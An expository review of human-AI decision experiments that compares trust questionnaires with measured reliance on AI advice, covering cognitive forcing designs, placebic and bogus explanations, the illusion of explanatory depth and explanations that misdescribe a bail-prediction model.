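Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published experiments that measured both trust, by questionnaire, and dependence, her term for using automation or agreeing with it. She calculated a mean correlation of .15 from 14 articles (.13 in her discussion), so trust accounted for about 2% of the variance in dependence. The individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, but the highest came from an experiment with six people. The largest sample, 360 people, yielded correlations of .30 with a lower degree of automation and .09 with a higher one.

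The mean may even be slightly too high, because one of the articles reported a significant correlation between trust and one form of dependence but omitted the figure for the nonsignificant correlation with the other.

A later review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also covered experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A company that improved its system and then surveyed its users would therefore tend to overestimate how much their behaviour had changed.

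Trust and dependence both rise with a system's reliability, even though they hardly correlate from person to person. If every dermatologist in a hospital trusts a better system a little more and follows it a little more often, average trust and average reliance will both rise, even if the most trusting dermatologists were never the ones who followed the system most. A questionnaire can thus be sensitive to a system's quality and still be a poor guide to what a given user will do. Adding an explanation normally doesn't change the system's accuracy, so these experiments give little reason to expect reliance to rise when trust rises after an explanation.

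Other influences can even push trust and behaviour in opposite directions. In one experiment that Patton reviewed, people trusted the automation less as their workload increased, but they also spent less time watching the task it was performing for them, presumably because they were too busy to act on their doubts.

### An experiment with student dropouts

Many of the studies behind these averages examined alarms, industrial controls and other older kinds of automation. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) examined the link between trust and reliance for an AI adviser, with and without explanations. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 second-year students, participants saw a table with details such as grades, family background and tuition debts, and predicted whether the student would graduate or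 drop out.

The student cases came from a Portuguese dataset that records each student's outcome. The researchers simulated the AI system because real models were right in more than 95% of cases, even with limited data, so following one would have been the obvious choice. The simulated advice was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%), close to the 70% that people scored on their own in a pilot study.

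About half of the participants used a one-step protocol and saw the advice at once. The others used a two-step protocol, giving their own answer first and then having the chance to revise it. In each group, about half also saw an explanation, which listed the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction and highlighted them in the table. Participants got no feedback during the task. At the end, they filled in a shortened version of Madsen and Gregor's scale.

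On average, participants agreed with 73% of the advice, and those in the two-step group switched to it in 35% of disagreements. Trust correlated at .25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so it accounted for about 6% of the variance in each. Agreement rates had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, so a participant whose trust was one standard deviation above average would be expected to agree with the system only about three points more often (0.25 × 12.5), or in about half a case more out of 15. Agreement and switch rates correlated at .70, partly because every switch to the advice also counts as an agreement.

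Explanations affected trust in one direction in the one-step protocol and in the other direction in the two-step protocol:

| Mean trust (1–5) | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Advice with explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

The interaction between explanations and protocol was significant (p < .01). A team that had used only the one-step protocol might have reported that explanations reduce trust, and a team that had used only the two-step protocol might have reported that they increase it. Neither result would have predicted reliance, because explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted the advice, either overall or when it was wrong. Participants who felt they knew little about the subject trusted the system less than others did, but relied on it just as much.

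The protocol, on the other hand, changed behaviour but had no overall effect on trust. People in the two-step group accepted wrong advice significantly more often (p = .001). This is surprising because Buçinca and colleagues had found that making people commit to an answer first reduces overreliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case became more open to the system's view of it. If the effect is real, a questionnaire alone would have missed it, but the result depends on only four pieces of wrong advice, the same four for everyone, so it might not hold for other students.

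### A stronger correlation

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of .425 between trust and the use of AI advice, so the two share 18% of their variance. In the experiment, 208 people looked at eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a verdict from a language model. Half of the verdicts were correct. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw neither. Everyone could open two documents containing the evidence the model had used. The study is also a chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

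The two measures overlap unusually closely in this design. Participants chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research" without having to say whether the claim was true, so every choice was a decision about whether to rely on the system. They then filled in the trust questionnaire, where four of the ten items ask about relying on the system or using its information, for example "I would not hesitate to use the information the AI system supplied to me". Someone who had just chosen the AI prediction for seven claims out of eight would find it awkward to disagree with that. The correlation therefore partly reflects participants describing the choices they had just made.

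The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports that trust and use of the AI prediction were negatively correlated within each of the three groups, at −.35, −.17 and −.35. The groups had almost the same average trust and similar rates of use, so these correlations can't combine to give the overall correlation of .425. They average −.29, which is also the correlation the paper gives between trust and use of the evidence. Perhaps they belong to that analysis, but that is a guess. The overall correlation may well be right, but it is less secure than the .25 from the student experiment.

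Even a correlation of .425 leaves a lot of room for error in predicting reliance from trust. If both measures follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, the more trusting person will also rely more on the system 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 58% for a correlation of .25 and 55% for .15.

### Are the correlations low because the measurements are poor?

Someone who believes in trust questionnaires could reply that these correlations underestimate the real relationship, because noise in either measure weakens a correlation. The standard formula is

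$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of trust score} \times \text{reliability of reliance score}}$$

The trust scores aren't the main source of noise. If their reliability is .90, which is typical of the values for the Jian scale, the correlation shrinks by only 5%. The record of people's choices is much noisier, because 15 cases are not many. Suppose that all the participants in the student experiment had the same 73% chance of accepting each piece of advice. Luck alone would then have given their agreement rates a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, and the actual figure was 12.5. On this assumption, only about a sixth of the variance reflects real differences between people, and the corrected correlation is

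$$\frac{.25}{\sqrt{.90 \times .165}} \approx .65$$

This figure is probably too high. Some students must have been easier to judge than others, and luck affects the total less when cases differ in this way. If the share of people who accepted the advice had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across cases, about a third of the variance in the total would reflect real differences between people, and the corrected correlation would be .46. Either way, the reply has some merit, since trust may be much more closely related to people's underlying tendency to rely on a system than .25 suggests.

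A high true correlation would not by itself make the questionnaire a useful substitute for recording choices. Noise in people's choices scatters them more widely around the trend but doesn't change its slope, so one standard deviation of extra trust goes with three extra points of agreement whether the true correlation is .25 or .65. If the true correlation is high, that is because participants barely differed in their tendency to rely on the system, so there was little to predict.

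The correlation may also be low because everyone in such an experiment uses the same system, which keeps trust and reliance within a narrow range. If some participants had used a terrible system and others an excellent one, both would have varied more and the correlation would probably have been higher. Experiments that varied the system's reliability support this. Researchers testing whether an explanation works can't avoid the narrow range, though, because they compare versions of the same system.

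A general rating of the system may also be a poor match for a series of specific choices, because general attitudes tend to predict what people do over many occasions better than what they do on any one of them. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because an agreement rate already sums up 15 occasions. Trust ratings collected after each piece of advice would probably track the choices more closely, but rating whether to trust a diagnosis is almost the same as deciding whether to accept it, and recording the decision would be simpler.

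Even a perfect measure of trust would not fully predict reliance, because reliance also depends on factors such as workload and self-confidence. In Patton's experiments, participants used automation more when their trust in it was high and their self-confidence, which trust questionnaires don't measure, was low.

### Why even a perfect correlation would not be enough

Suppose a questionnaire predicted reliance perfectly, and the three dermatologists from the earlier example filled it in. A and C would get identical trust scores because they agree with the system equally often, although C gets ten more images right. B would get the highest score, but he also does worse than C.

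The questionnaire would have the same weakness as the agreement rate and the switch rate, which don't depend on whether the advice was right. To learn whether trusting users are better or worse at spotting errors, researchers would have to correlate trust separately with how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

In the fact-checking experiment, the correlation of .425 is between trust and the total number of AI predictions that people used, so it doesn't show whether more trusting participants accepted more of the right predictions, more of the wrong ones, or both. Overall, participants used the AI prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, so they distinguished right predictions from wrong ones fairly well. The gap was between 37 and 39 points in all three groups, so explanations did not detectably widen it, even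 though people rated the written explanations as more helpful than the bare verdict.

Some evidence suggests that trust could go with worse discrimination. In the same experiment, people with higher trust said they used the AI system's explanations more (r = .26) and the underlying evidence less (r = −.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Similarly, Patton found that people in eye-tracking studies who trusted automation more spent less time checking on it. The average correlation was −.31, but it comes from only three results, one of them based on six people. Users who check less will miss more errors if checking is how they find them, but they lose nothing when the advice is right. Neither Warren and colleagues nor Patton reports whether the people who checked less also accepted more wrong advice.

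## What happened when ratings and decisions were compared in the same experiment?

Designers usually survey users to choose between versions of a system, which doesn't require predicting what each user will do. Even if trust poorly predicts an individual's reliance, the version with the higher average rating might still lead to better decisions. To check this, researchers have to give people more than one kind of explanation, collect ratings of each, and score the decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) did this with photographs of food.

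### Judging the fat on a plate

Participants judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients in each of 24 meals. They had help from a simulated AI system, whose answers the researchers had scripted. The system was right 75% of the time, so it made six mistakes.

For half of the meals, the explanation was a set of photographs of four other meals that the system treated as similar. The paper calls this an inductive explanation, because users have to work out from examples what the system has detected. For the other half, the explanation was a list of the main ingredients the system had recognized, which the paper calls deductive because users reason from general facts about ingredients to the meal in front of them. Either kind could expose a mistake. One plate held churros with chocolate, but the example photographs showed that the system had misidentified them as sweet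 potato fries with barbecue sauce. For another meal, the ingredient list included avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

The first experiment used a proxy task, an artificial test in place of the real decision. Researchers use such tasks to find out whether people understand how a system works. The 183 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, saw the true fat content of each meal and had to predict the system's answer. In the second experiment, 102 people from the same marketplace made the real decision by judging the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no help, 19 saw the system's advice without explanations, and 65 saw advice with both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session.

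| | Examples (inductive) | Ingredient list (deductive) |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Mean trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions of the system's answer | 64% | 64% |
| **Real decision** | | |
| Mean trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

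In the proxy task, people trusted the examples more (p = .02), preferred them (p = .001) and found them less mentally demanding. In the real task, they trusted the ingredient lists more (p = .01) and preferred them (p = .05), and 68% said the lists were more helpful. Yet they did better with the examples when the system was wrong (p = .01), so a designer who picked the more trusted version in the real task would have picked the one with which people caught fewer of the system's errors.

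Because each question had only two possible answers, these accuracy figures also show how often people took the advice. With examples, people accepted 78% of the right advice and 37% of the wrong advice, a gap of 41 points. With ingredient lists, they accepted 81% of the right advice and 52% of the wrong advice, a gap of 29 points. The examples therefore helped people more in telling right advice from wrong, a difference that the ratings did not reflect.

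The reversal in trust between the two tasks is small on a five-point scale, but it is unlikely to be due to chance, since the difference was significant in both tasks and in opposite directions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect it has to do with effort, because people can't do the proxy task properly without studying the explanations. The experiments also differed in other ways; for example, the second paid $5 instead of $2, and only the first told people the true fat content.

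The proxy task's ratings favoured the version that turned out to be better at exposing errors, but that may be luck, as people predicted the system's answers equally well with both versions. Participants matched the system only 64% of the time, although they should have matched it about 75% of the time by ignoring the explanations and always giving the true answer. They spent an average of seven minutes on the whole session, or less than 18 seconds per meal, so many of them probably didn't study the explanations closely even in this task.

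### Where the ratings were right

However, ratings and accuracy in the real task were both higher with explanations than without them. People who saw explanations trusted the system more than people who saw only its advice (3.56 against 3.17), found it more helpful (3.78 against 3.26) and felt that they understood it better (3.84 against 3.67). They also got more answers right (74% against 68%, p = .02), so a designer who used a questionnaire to decide whether to include explanations at all would have made the right choice.

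Even between the two kinds of explanation, the ratings were misleading only for cases where the system was wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Weighted by how often the system was right, it was about 74% with examples and 73% with ingredient lists. The scores were this close because people did slightly better with the lists when the advice was correct, and correct advice was much more common. The gap would change with the system's error rate. If people behaved the same way but the system were right only half of the time, examples would lead by six points. If it were right more than 83% of the time, lists would lead, assuming their small advantage on correct advice is real, though that advantage wasn't significant.

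The favourable result for ratings has a statistical problem. The 84 people who received advice gave 2,016 answers, and the test of whether explanations improved accuracy treated each answer as a separate observation. But 24 answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of 24 people, because some people are better at judging food. If people's true accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, which would not be unusual, the p-value would rise from .02 to about .13 by a rough calculation. The test of whether explanations raised trust has the same problem, probably more severely, because people tend to repeat their earlier trust ratings. The comparison between examples and ingredient lists avoids the problem by comparing the same person's results under both kinds of explanation. So the experiment provides stronger evidence that ratings can mislead than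 that they can be accurate.

Buçinca and colleagues say they repeated both experiments with an almost identical setup and found the same pattern of significance in the main results, though they don't give the figures. Repeating an experiment makes a fluke less likely, but if they analysed the repeats in the same way, those p-values would be too low for the same reason.

It is also unclear why explanations improved accuracy. People without help scored 46%, slightly worse than tossing a coin, so accuracy could have risen with explanations just because people followed the system more often. The paper doesn't report how the group without explanations did when the advice was right and when it was wrong, which would help to settle this. People in the experiment had little chance to show complementary performance, and their 74% accuracy with explanations was no better than the system's alone.

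Without advice, people were right on only 46% of meals. With ingredient lists, they accepted 52% of the wrong advice, but this doesn't necessarily show serious overreliance, because they would probably have got about as many of those meals wrong on their own. With examples, they were right on 63% of the meals the system got wrong, which is better than the unaided group did on all meals. This was possible because the question had only two answers. A user who realizes that the system has confused churros with fries has a good reason to give the opposite answer, even if she doesn't know how much fat churros contain.

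The groups were small, with only 18 people working unaided and 19 seeing advice alone. The 65 people who saw explanations each encountered only about three errors with each kind of explanation. The participants were paid crowd workers with no stake in the fat content of the meals, and a dietitian accountable for mistakes might study the explanations more carefully. The researchers also designed the system's errors so that the explanations would reveal them, whereas a real system can make a mistake and still give a plausible explanation for it.

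Comparing a single pair of explanation types can show that ratings sometimes mislead, but not how often. The experiment tested the hypothesis that subjective measures "may not predict" how well people and AI perform together. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) says it showed that subjective measures could not be used to predict performance, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The experiment is also old by the standards of the field. Its scripted system gave one answer and one fixed explanation per meal, and users couldn't question it as they can a chatbot.

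### Eleven people thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues invited 11 new participants, mostly graduate students, to a lab to understand why people preferred one version. The participants did the real decision task with both kinds of explanation and said what they were thinking as they worked.

In the interviews, participants gave some reasons for trusting each version. One took the example photographs as a sign that the system was backed by data. Another reasoned that a system able to recognize a steak probably knew more than she did about the fat in steak. Participants lost little trust over mistakes they could understand, but more over mistakes that seemed inconsistent with the system's other mistakes. For instance, a participant who thought the system relied on shape and colour couldn't see why it had recognized some desserts and missed another.

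Unexpectedly, eight of the 11 students preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. In the online version of the same task, most people had preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. The students' ratings resembled those from the proxy task.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that thinking aloud changed how the students worked. To put their reasoning into words, people have to pay attention to the explanation and decide what they think of it, as people in the proxy task also had to. When they work silently, they can glance at the advice and move on. If this is right, a think-aloud study may be a poor way to learn what people do with explanations when they work silently.

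The result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If each student had been as likely to prefer the examples as the online participants were (37%), eight or more out of 11 would have done so only about 2% of the time. But the students also differed from the online participants in education and worked in a lab with a researcher present. To separate the effect of thinking aloud from these differences, the researchers would have needed a second group of students who did the task in silence.

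The students' own accounts of how they dealt with errors were unreliable too. Many said the examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when examples were shown. Some hadn't noticed that the meal was different from the four in the photographs, and others thought it was similar enough. In the online study, the examples had helped people reject wrong advice, so the two studies conflict on the main behavioural result as well as on preference. Only 11 students took part, so the conflict could easily be due to chance.

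### Making people think before they accept advice

If thinking aloud makes people pay more attention, an interface might too. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with cognitive forcing functions, designs that interrupt a quick judgement to get people to think before they decide. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

The task was again about food, but harder. Participants saw a meal and had to replace its highest-carbohydrate ingredient with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. They chose first the ingredient to replace and then its replacement, each from a list of about ten. A simulated system identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognize that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrates. It explained its suggestions by showing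 how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar the flavour would be.

The experiment compared six designs. One gave no AI help. Two simple explanation designs showed the AI's suggestion and its explanation at once, and one of these added a confidence figure when the system was uncertain. In the three forcing designs, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, only after giving their own answer, or only after waiting 30 seconds while the screen claimed that the AI was processing the image. The forcing designs used the same explanation as the basic simple design, so any difference between these four designs came from how people got the advice.

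Each participant used two designs, with 12 scored meals and three system errors in each. Some also saw one of three exploratory designs that the paper doesn't report. The analysis covers 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, after the researchers excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate.

| | No AI | Simple explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
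| Right ingredient removed, system wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the system's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| System seemed complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48% (p = .003). When the AI's advice was wrong, however, people still found the right ingredient only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people without AI. When the researchers scored the complete decision, including the replacement, overreliance was 30% with simple explanations and 26% with forcing, not a significant difference.

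Forcing did not significantly improve overall accuracy either, although Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that it would. Accuracy rose by 19 points when the system was wrong but by only one point over all meals, so forcing must have reduced accuracy when the system was right. The averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%.

This loss is smaller than we would expect if people had only become more reluctant to take advice. Their own judgement was right about 40% of the time for these meals, so following the system 16 points less often, whether it was right or wrong, would have lowered their accuracy on right advice by nearly ten points instead of five. This suggests that they got somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, but the averages have standard errors of two or three points, so it isn't certain.

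The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the results don't show which worked best. The evidence for the answer-first design alone is therefore weaker than the evidence for the three designs on average, which makes the opposite result in the student dropout experiment less surprising.

In *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, a researcher who signs as Jessica (2022) suggests using the effect of making people stop and think to estimate how much attention alone can improve decisions. Designers can use this estimate as a baseline, so that they don't credit a new kind of explanation with an improvement that a short interruption would also have produced.

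### Did people dislike the designs that helped them?

People generally prefer to avoid mental effort, according to an analysis of more than 100 studies described in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, so they might well dislike forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues report in their abstract that the designs that reduced overreliance the most received the least favourable ratings, but the average ratings only partly support this. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but the differences in trust and preference were not significant, and people found the task as difficult with the forcing designs as with the others.

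The stronger evidence comes from correlations. Trust and preference both correlated negatively with accuracy when the system was wrong. People who trusted the system more accepted its wrong ingredient choices more often, but they did not accept its right choices significantly more often. For the complete decision, trust was not significantly correlated with accepting either right or wrong advice.

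Perceived difficulty was also a misleading guide to performance. People who found the task harder were better at identifying the ingredient when the system was wrong and worse when it was right.

These correlations combine differences between people with differences between designs. They would be negative if more trusting people did worse with every design, even if each person trusted all the designs equally. The paper interprets them as a trade-off between designs, but average trust barely differed between the two types of design, so differences between people may account for much of the result. Accuracy may also have influenced trust. People rated the system after using it, and those who had noticed that it overlooked the rice had a reason to rate it lower.

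The effect of forcing also varied with need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. Participants answered four questionnaire items on the trait, and the researchers split them at the median into high and low groups. When the system was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the complete decision from 2% to 11% in the high group (p = .002) and from 3% to 6% in the low group, an increase that was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could therefore widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't.

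That worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Both groups improved significantly at choosing which ingredient to remove, and by similar amounts (21 and 17 points). The analysis also tests each group separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. In fact, with simple explanations, the high group accepted 77% of the system's wrong choices, compared with 50% for the low group. The low group instead made more mistakes of its own.

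The ratings differed more clearly. People in the high group trusted the forcing designs less than the simple ones (3.56 against 3.89) and liked them less (3.44 against 3.75), while the low group's ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of design. A company that surveyed only people who enjoy mental effort would have had good reason to drop the forcing designs, even though those people gained at least as much from them as anyone else.

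### Later tests with language models

This experiment and the fat-content experiment both used scripted systems and predate the widespread use of chatbots. Two later studies tried similar ideas with advice or drafts from GPT-4o, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that an AI model had written for five tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The group that only identified assumptions overrelied least, but the group that did both exercises gave the highest ratings for helpfulness.

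The pattern resembles the earlier mismatch, but the study supports it only weakly. Overreliance did not differ significantly between any of the forcing designs and the condition without forcing. The paper's accuracy results are also inconsistent, since the assumptions group has the highest accuracy in the raw figures but the lowest in the statistical model meant to check them.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people difficult law-school admission questions and photographs of jars of beans to count. They used a two-step protocol to compare plain advice from a model with three alternatives, which added a disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, or left the answer implicit so that people had to work it out. The alternatives reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on the advice in general, even when it was right. Only the disclaimer improved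 appropriate reliance, and only on the law-school questions.

Of the three, highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and it lowered people's opinion of the advice. A designer therefore can't correct for misleading ratings by choosing whatever users like least.

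## Why can an explanation raise trust without improving decisions?

An explanation may raise users' trust in a system for reasons unrelated to whether its advice is right. Designers hope that users will read the explanation, judge whether the system's reasoning is sound and adjust their trust to match, but a rise in trust doesn't necessarily mean they have done so. According to *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025), earlier work assumes that explanation comes first and trust follows, because people trust what they understand.

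### Reasons that contain no information

In a 1978 psychology experiment, a researcher approached people at a library's copying machine and asked to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Adding "because I have to make copies" worked about as well (93%), even though it gave people no new information.

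*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such empty reasons, which it calls placebic explanations, also work for software. Thirty people planned meals with a mock-up of a nutrition app for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group got no explanations, and another got placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third got real ones, which described how the app calculated calories and how certain it was.

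| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed strongly | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small, but a gap as wide as two against nine would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This is fairly direct evidence that an empty explanation can raise trust ratings.

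The evidence on choices is less clear, because one of the placebic explanations wasn't quite empty. It included the claim that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The appeal to the algorithm explains nothing, but the claim about the result could still matter to someone choosing a meal, and the group without explanations apparently never saw it. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The choice also had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust led to worse choices.

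In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people a task with right answers, which was to say whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. Participants then saw predictions from a simulated AI system that was right half of the time. Half of them also saw what the researchers call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have no connection to how the system works. The researchers had ChatGPT write these, telling it to justify each prediction with a line of the lyrics that they had picked at random. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, and nobody remarked on this, although participants had been told that the system knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics.

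On a trust scale from −2 to 2, the median score was −0.22 with bogus explanations and −0.55 without them. But both groups switched to the system's answer in 8% of disagreements, so trust appeared to rise while reliance stayed the same. This evidence is weak because only 31 of the 80 people filled in the trust questionnaire, and none of the differences between the groups in trust or switching was significant. The group with explanations had also done better on its own (70% right against 63%), which gave it less reason to switch.

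An explanation doesn't always raise trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An empty, or "placebic", explanation probably has to look reasonable to raise trust. Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing real explanations with placebic ones as well as with none, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given any reason at all.

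### Feeling that one understands

An explanation can also make users think they understand a system better than they do. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. The participants then tried to write step-by-step accounts of how four of the items worked, and afterward they rated their understanding lower. They had overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures.

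*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. A dermatologist could make the same mistake with a heat map. She knows that the bright region mattered to the system, and may think she therefore knows how the system tells a melanoma from a mole.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested directly for the illusion in explainable AI, with 40 people they observed and 107 online crowd workers. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Shading showed how much each detail about the applicant had raised or lowered the prediction. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers had examined it.

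The shading explains one prediction at a time, and users have to work out the general pattern for themselves. For example, a model might count self-employment against applicants with a bad credit record but ignore it for everyone else. A lender who has seen three self-employed applicants with bad records may think she knows how the model treats self-employment, and be wrong about a fourth whose record is good. Chromik and colleagues' hypotheses were about understanding, not trust or the quality of lending decisions, so their experiment supports only the first step of this mechanism. The later steps are inferred.

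*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured understanding, trust and decisions in the same experiment. The 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with AI advice that was right for seven of the ten. One group got only the advice. The others could also consult five kinds of explanation, such as which details mattered most or what change would flip the prediction. They used either a dashboard or one of three chat interfaces. The first chat used buttons, the second also steered people towards the details they had relied on themselves, and the third used GPT-4 and let them type any question.

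He and colleagues report how often people agreed with the advice and how often they were right. Because there were only two possible answers, readers can use these averages to calculate how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice, to within about two percentage points.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Button chat | Steered chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
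| Agreed with the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Final answers right | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Accepted right advice (calculated) | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Accepted wrong advice (calculated) | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |

Every version of the explanations made people accept more advice, but the increase was larger for wrong advice than for right advice. The share of correct first answers that people kept after receiving wrong advice (RSR) fell from 57% without explanations to 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 chat. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the system's 70%. Participants had only three system errors to catch, and the researchers had chosen two of them from cases where the model was highly confident, so these errors may have been unusually hard to spot.

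The effect on trust was smaller than the abstract suggests. Understanding and trust did not differ significantly between the chat interface and the dashboard, although the abstract presents the chat interface as better on both. Compared with advice alone, explanations significantly raised only one of three trust scores, the one for how understandable and predictable the system seemed. The scores for its reliability and for general trust did not change significantly.

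To check what people had learned about the model, the researchers also asked which three details had influenced their decision and compared these with the details that had influenced the model. People who used the GPT-4 chat did worst, although they found the explanations about as clear and useful as the other groups did. He and colleagues attribute the overreliance to an illusion of explanatory depth. That fits the results, but they proposed it afterwards. Unlike Chromik and colleagues, they did not ask people to rate their understanding again after testing it, and they added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up.

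People's feeling that they understood the influential details was almost unrelated to their accuracy (r = .05), while their scores on the test of actual understanding correlated with accuracy at .33. But people score higher on that test when they think like the model, and if the model is more accurate than they are, thinking like it will get them more answers right even if they never catch one of its mistakes. The correlations therefore don't establish that actual understanding improves decisions and the feeling of it doesn't.

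### The effort of checking

Users who do not feel they understand may still accept advice because checking it is too much work. In the loan experiment, participants had little to gain from checking. They earned about £8 an hour, plus 5p for each right decision. Accepting all of the advice would lose them 5p on three loans out of ten, so even a perfect way of checking was worth only 1.5p per loan, or about seven seconds' pay. A dermatologist has much more to lose by missing a melanoma, but she also has less time to check.

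Researchers have directly tested how effort affects decisions. The cognitive forcing designs described earlier interrupted people, which led them to accept fewer wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce overreliance when they made a hard answer easier to check.

Lack of effort can't fully explain the loan results, though. People spent an average of 22 minutes on the experiment without explanations, 34 with the dashboard and 62 with the GPT-4 chat. They can't have spent all the extra time thinking about the loans, because the chat interfaces made them view at least two explanations per applicant. The explanations may also have been of little use for checking the model's predictions, because they all described what the model had done with an applicant's details. A user could study them closely and still not know whether the applicant was creditworthy,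 unless she knew enough about lending to see that the model's reasons were bad.

Effort explains why decisions might fail to improve, but not why trust would rise. A rise in trust requires that people also think better of systems whose explanations are easy to follow. *The Flatland Fallacy* describes a general tendency for simple accounts to make people feel that they understand something complicated. The evidence from AI explanations is indirect. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compared full explanations of a software agent's behaviour with contrastive ones, which cover only why it chose one action over a particular alternative. People trusted the agent less with full explanations than with contrastive ones or with none. The paper suggests that the full explanations were too long or complex, but this is speculation because the experiment wasn't designed to isolate length.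 People also didn't consistently prefer the contrastive explanations.

### Convincing explanations that misdescribe the model

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the system reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation can be more convincing than a faithful one. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed this in *How do I fool you?* with a model for bail decisions. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant such a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

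The researchers then built a classifier that did the opposite. It used race and gender, ignored jail terms and missed court dates, and predicted correctly for 83% of the defendants in the test data. They also generated three sets of simple rules as explanations of it. A common way to judge such an explanation is its fidelity, which is how often its rules give the same answer as the model:

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - P(\text{explanation's answer} \neq \text{model's answer})$$

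An explanation can have high fidelity and still give the wrong reasons for a model's predictions. If two features always have the same value, a rule that uses one gives the same answers as a rule that uses the other. Other facts about a defendant don't predict race perfectly, but they correlated with it strongly enough for all three explanations to match the classifier in at least 97% of cases.

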